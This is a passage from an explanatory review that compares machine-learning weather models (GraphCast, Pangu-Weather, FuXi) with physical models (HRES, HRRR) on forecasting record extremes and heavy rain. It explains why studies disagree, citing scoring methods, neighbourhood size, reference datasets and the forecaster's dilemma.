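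Biegert and colleagues applied this to forecasts for 2020 from three machine-learning models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) and from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. The forecasts covered pressure, temperature, wind and rain over the globe, one to ten days ahead, although Pangu-Weather does not forecast rain. For exceedances of monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable at every lead time. Above the 99th percentile, FuXi had the best score in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

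Few of those local wins were statistically significant. In 93.5% of the combinations, no model was significantly better than all its rivals, and in another 3.4% every machine-learning model beat HRES but none stood out from the others. A map that colours each place by its winner would therefore greatly overstate the local differences between models. The evidence for the machine-learning models is the consistency of the global averages.

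The converted scores measure potential, because the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes that it then scores. To check how much this matters, Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020 for Pangu-Weather and HRES. The ranking above the 99th percentile mostly held, but both models scored worse than their potential, with scores roughly six times as high for pressure one day ahead. The check failed for records because the converted distributions contain only values that occurred in the fitting years. They give a new record zero probability, so both models get the same score. A good potential score at the record therefore shows that a model's values contain information about records, but not that a user could have used that information to give a warning in advance.

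### Heavy rain and the size of the neighbourhood

Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast, which has a grid spacing of about 25 km, with the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physical model with 3 km spacing that US forecasters use widely. They scored 973 runs from January 2022 to August 2024 on six-hour rainfall at gauges across the contiguous United States, up to 48 hours ahead. The threshold was each site's 99th percentile, which they took from ERA5 because many gauges lack long records.

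Point-by-point scoring penalizes a detailed model twice for putting a storm in slightly the wrong place. Suppose the threshold is 30 mm, and 40 mm falls at one gauge and nothing at another 10 km away. A detailed model forecasts nothing for the wet gauge and 50 mm for the dry one, so its twCRPS is 10 mm at the wet gauge and 20 mm at the dry one. A smooth model that forecasts 15 mm at both gauges scores 10 mm and 0 mm. Its total is a third of the detailed model's, and therefore better, even though it forecast no rain above the threshold.

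To avoid this, Loveday and Hertneky treated the grid cells around a gauge as the members of an ensemble. If one seventh of the detailed model's cells near each gauge have 50 mm and the rest stay below 30 mm, its twCRPS becomes 7.6 mm at the wet gauge and 0.4 mm at the dry one, and it beats the smooth model. They paired neighbourhoods of similar area:

| Area | HRRR cells | GraphCast cells | Better CRPS | Better twCRPS above the 99th percentile |
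|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell each | 1 | 1 | HRRR in the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast at all lead times |
| About 21 × 27 km | 63 | 1 | HRRR at all lead times | HRRR at short lead times only |
| About 63 × 81 km | 567 | 9 | HRRR at all lead times | HRRR at short lead times only |

When each forecast used a single grid cell, HRRR had the better CRPS on the first day and GraphCast had the better twCRPS. Widening the neighbourhood improved HRRR's scores in the tail much more than GraphCast's. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's early lead may come from its use of radar data. Above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at a lead time of six hours and with the largest neighbourhoods.

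In the middle row, HRRR has a distribution of 63 values and GraphCast has a single value, so some of HRRR's advantage may come from stating uncertainty. Loveday and Hertneky used the uncorrected scores on purpose, because they wanted to judge the set of nearby values that a meteorologist would see on a map. The first row is more relevant to someone who reads off the value for a single town.

GraphCast also forecast heavy rain much less often than the gauges recorded it, and HRRR was still much less smooth than GraphCast after averaging over 63 cells. To separate this bias from the information in the forecasts, Loveday and Hertneky corrected each grid cell's values with a curve fitted to the observations and rescored the models. Above the 99th percentile, HRRR still led at six hours for the paired neighbourhoods. For the largest neighbourhoods, GraphCast was ahead from 24 hours on, though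 not significantly.

### Why the studies disagree

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, compared the same four models as Biegert and colleagues and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On cases after 2017 that broke a local record, HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The machine-learning models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, with larger errors when the previous record was exceeded by more. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with conditions beyond their training data.

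Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that selecting more extreme outcomes makes even an ideal forecast of the mean look worse, so the growing error does not by itself show that a forecast is flawed. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster's average shortfall grows from 1.38 for outcomes above the 95th percentile to 1.78 for those above the 99th.

The reference data matter as well. In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's own analysis and the machine-learning models against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the question for 2020, on a coarser grid and with every model scored against the same data. The table shows the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, two days ahead on cases that broke an ERA5 record:

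| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against ECMWF's starting fields (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against ECMWF's starting fields (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES goes from worst to best when only the reference changes. The choice of reference can't be the whole explanation, because HRES still performed best in Zhang and colleagues' comparison where all models shared ECMWF's analysis.

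For wind, HRES has the smallest error under either reference, yet GraphCast beat it on wind records in the study by Biegert and colleagues. The number of records each model forecast helps to explain the difference. In 2020, 2,676 cases broke the wind record in ERA5. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and GraphCast only 1,210. Scoring only the records that occurred therefore favours HRES, an example of the forecaster's dilemma. When Van Velthoven and colleagues instead selected the cases in which both models had forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (0.90 m/s, compared with 1.11 m/s for HRES), and the two were almost equal against ECMWF's starting fields.

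Biegert and colleagues give a similar explanation. A model trained on squared error produces forecasts milder than the extremes, but its higher forecasts can still precede the more extreme days, as Model A's do in the five-day example. In their parallel work with Zhang, all models started from the same analysis and were scored against it. Selecting the records of 2022 by outcome favoured HRES. After conversion to distributions, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead of the machine-learning models. The team attributed the change in ranking mainly to miscalibration, as the machine-learning models' errors were mostly misses and those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The result of Zhang and colleagues is therefore more relevant to someone who must act on the raw value, while the converted scores are more relevant to a weather service that can correct its forecasts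 statistically.

The studies' results for rain also differ, but neither refutes the other, because they concern different physical models, definitions of heavy rain and observations. Biegert and colleagues found GraphCast ahead of the physical model at every lead time, while Loveday and Hertneky found HRRR ahead at short lead times. Biegert and colleagues averaged all forecasts onto a coarse grid, where a 3 km model would lose most of its detail, and used ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, which is too dry over the United States. Loveday and Hertneky used rain gauges and evaluated HRRR on its own grid.
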